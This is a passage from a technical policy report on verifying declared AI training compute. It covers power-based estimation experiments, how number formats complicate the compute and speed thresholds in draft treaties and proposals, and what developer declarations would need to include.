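Here $P$ is the power in watts and $\eta$ is the number of operations per joule. This efficiency is hard to establish because it depends on the number format, how much data moves to and from memory, the clock speed and the cooling. The outside temperature can also matter. Meta saw its training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. Baker and colleagues expect that a reading may sometimes give only a set of possible totals, such as one if the chip was training and another if it was running a finished model.

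An experiment in 2026 tested the idea on two Nvidia V100 chips. The researcher wrote a program that imitated language model training on random tokens and ran it in 91 configurations, varying the model's width, depth, context length and batch size. Three configurations didn't keep the chips busy enough to resemble real training, which left 88 workloads. The researcher ran each workload ten times and recorded power, memory activity and traffic between the chips.

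With power as the only signal, the estimator amounts to

$$C = \frac{E - P_0 t}{e}$$

where $E$ is the energy used above the idle level, $P_0$ is a fixed overhead, $t$ is the duration and $e$ is the energy per operation. The researcher fitted the constants to two thirds of the workloads, tested them on the rest and repeated this with 200 random splits. PyTorch's operation counter supplied the true totals.

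| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory activity, chip-to-chip traffic | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power only | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three, plus duration | 10.4% |

Adding memory and traffic made the linear formula worse. The neural network made better use of them, but it beat power alone by only 2.5 percentage points. This small difference helps inspectors, because a power meter is much easier to install than a tap on the links between chips. An error of 10 percent would also be well within the 30 percent margin that the European Commission allows.

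These results don't justify expecting the same accuracy in a frontier data centre. The tests used two V100 chips, which date from 2017 and are too few to reproduce the communication and failures of a large cluster. The models were at most 2,048 numbers wide, compared with 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. The estimator was also trained and tested on the same kind of jobs. A median does not reflect the worst cases, and the three-signal linear formula was off by more than 20 percent on many workloads. The power readings came from the chips' own sensors, which a rival state would have little reason to trust.

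For declared compute, the experiment's most important limit is that every workload ran in FP16. If a newer chip performs twice as many operations in FP8 at the same power, each operation uses half the energy. An estimator calibrated in FP16 would give half the true total, an error about five times the experiment's median error. The inspector would have to calibrate the estimator for each format and know which format was in use.

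Each new type of chip would need its own calibration. Enskat and Wiesner note that power models rely on measurements specific to one chip design and carry over poorly to chips from other makers and generations. They also point out that external meters are more accurate than built-in sensors but hard to install across a large cluster.

Errors grow when the developer is uncooperative. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that in this case power readings alone constrain total compute only weakly. A declared number format narrows the range of possible totals. Even a perfect meter's readings would include recomputation, which the inspector would have to subtract.

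### What the draft agreements limit

An inspector also needs to know which quantity an agreement limits. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the limits in four proposals: the draft treaty, Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Limits on speed or cluster size |
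|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | Monitored above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | Licensed above $10^{17}$ FLOP/s, banned above $10^{19}$ |
| Keep the Future Human | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | Licensed above $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, banned above $10^{20}$ |

The draft treaty also bans further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP. Its definition of FLOP, described earlier, covers precision explicitly, so an inspector can apply it to a 4-bit run without conversion. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define training compute as a total in FLOP or other units, without specifying a number format.

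Leaving out the number format does little harm when a law sets a threshold for total compute, as the American laws discussed earlier do, but it is a serious omission when the law limits speed. One Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has a peak of $2.9 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s in BF16 and $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ in NVFP4. Under a licensing limit of $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, the rack would be exempt if its 16-bit speed were counted and over the limit if its 4-bit speed were counted.

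The draft treaty's cluster limit has the ambiguity between 16-bit speed and TPP described earlier. The draft also uses the number 15,824 with two meanings, as the TPP of one H100 (989 trillion operations per second times 16 bits) and as the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 times 16 chips). A reader who mixes them up would be wrong by a factor of 16. The draft also caps a cluster's memory at that of 16 H100s, 1,280 gigabytes, and this limit doesn't depend on the number format.

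Specifying a number format can do more harm than leaving it out. A published draft for a global compute cap defines FLOP as single-precision (32-bit) operations. Modern chips multiply numbers of 16 bits or fewer, though they often add the products in 32-bit precision. Read literally, the definition would cover at most the additions, or about half of the operations in a training run.

Another proposal gives each format a fixed coefficient, for example 0.7 for a multiplication in NF4 (a 4-bit format different from NVFP4), 1.0 for FP8 and 1.2 for FP16. Relative to FP16, a 4-bit operation counts as 0.58 and an 8-bit one as 0.83. For the two 4-bit runs used earlier to test weighting rules, these coefficients give 0.66 for the mixture of experts and 0.73 for the dense model. The loss-based estimates were 0.78 and 0.69, so the coefficients come closer than either equal counting or weighting by bits.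 The better match may be luck, since the coefficients are negotiable under the proposal, and fixed coefficients can't account for a loss gap that changes with scale or recipe.

Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only two include restrictions on a chip's speed or precision. If such a restriction limited a GB200 to multiplying in BF16, an inspector could use chip-hours to determine total training compute to within a factor of 3 instead of 12.

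### What a declaration would have to contain

A developer would have to declare the items below for someone else to reproduce both the analytic count and the hardware count. The last column is a rough judgement of how reluctant developers are to disclose each item.

| Item | Why it is needed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters in each phase | Analytic count | High, unless the model is public |
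| Training tokens in each phase | Analytic count | High |
| Layers, width, sequence lengths and frozen parts | Attention and partial training | High, unless the model is public |
| Number format by phase and layer | Choice of peak, estimate of lost quality | Medium |
| Chip-hours by chip type and phase, including downtime | Hardware count | Low to medium |
| Peak used, with its format, and whether dense or sparse | Hardware count | None |
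| MFU by phase, the hours it covers and how it treats attention | Hardware count | Low to medium |
| HFU, or the amount of recomputation, by phase | Converting chip logs into declared compute | Low to medium |

A developer can disclose that a run used the NVFP4 number format without revealing much, but listing which layers stayed in BF16 would reveal part of the training recipe. The developer could instead give the share of operations in each format, which is enough to calculate an average peak throughput.

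The declaration should also state where the utilization figure comes from. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports an error in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software. The software counted operations as if the experts in a mixture of experts worked at the model's full width, when they worked on shorter lists of numbers. It reported an MFU of 54 percent for one job, while a measurement based on the hardware gave 26 percent. The corrected MFU was 18 percent, so the software had counted about three times as many operations as it should have.

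The independent measurement exposed this mistake. Declaring both counts would not have done so if both had relied on the software's operation counter. In another case, correcting the counter brought the MFU to within 3 or 4 percent of the hardware measurement. A declaration should therefore include utilization measured on the chips, even when the developer has a more precise figure from the model's design.

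As a further check, a regulator could estimate chip-hours from the energy used in training and compare them with the declared chip-hours. The AI Act already requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption, along with its training time and computing resources. The comparison would catch careless errors but would not reliably catch fraud, because the developer supplies all of these figures.

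Full disclosure lets an inspector reproduce both counts, but it reveals the size of the dataset, at least to the inspector. The hardware count alone keeps that size confidential.

Baker and colleagues propose confining such details to a secure facility, where the inspector can re-run parts of the training and take away only the result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the necessary computing infrastructure, which both sides would have to trust, "a tall order". Even a successful re-run on a small cluster would confirm only the number format and the operations per token, not the utilization of the full run, because large clusters lose more time to communication and failures.
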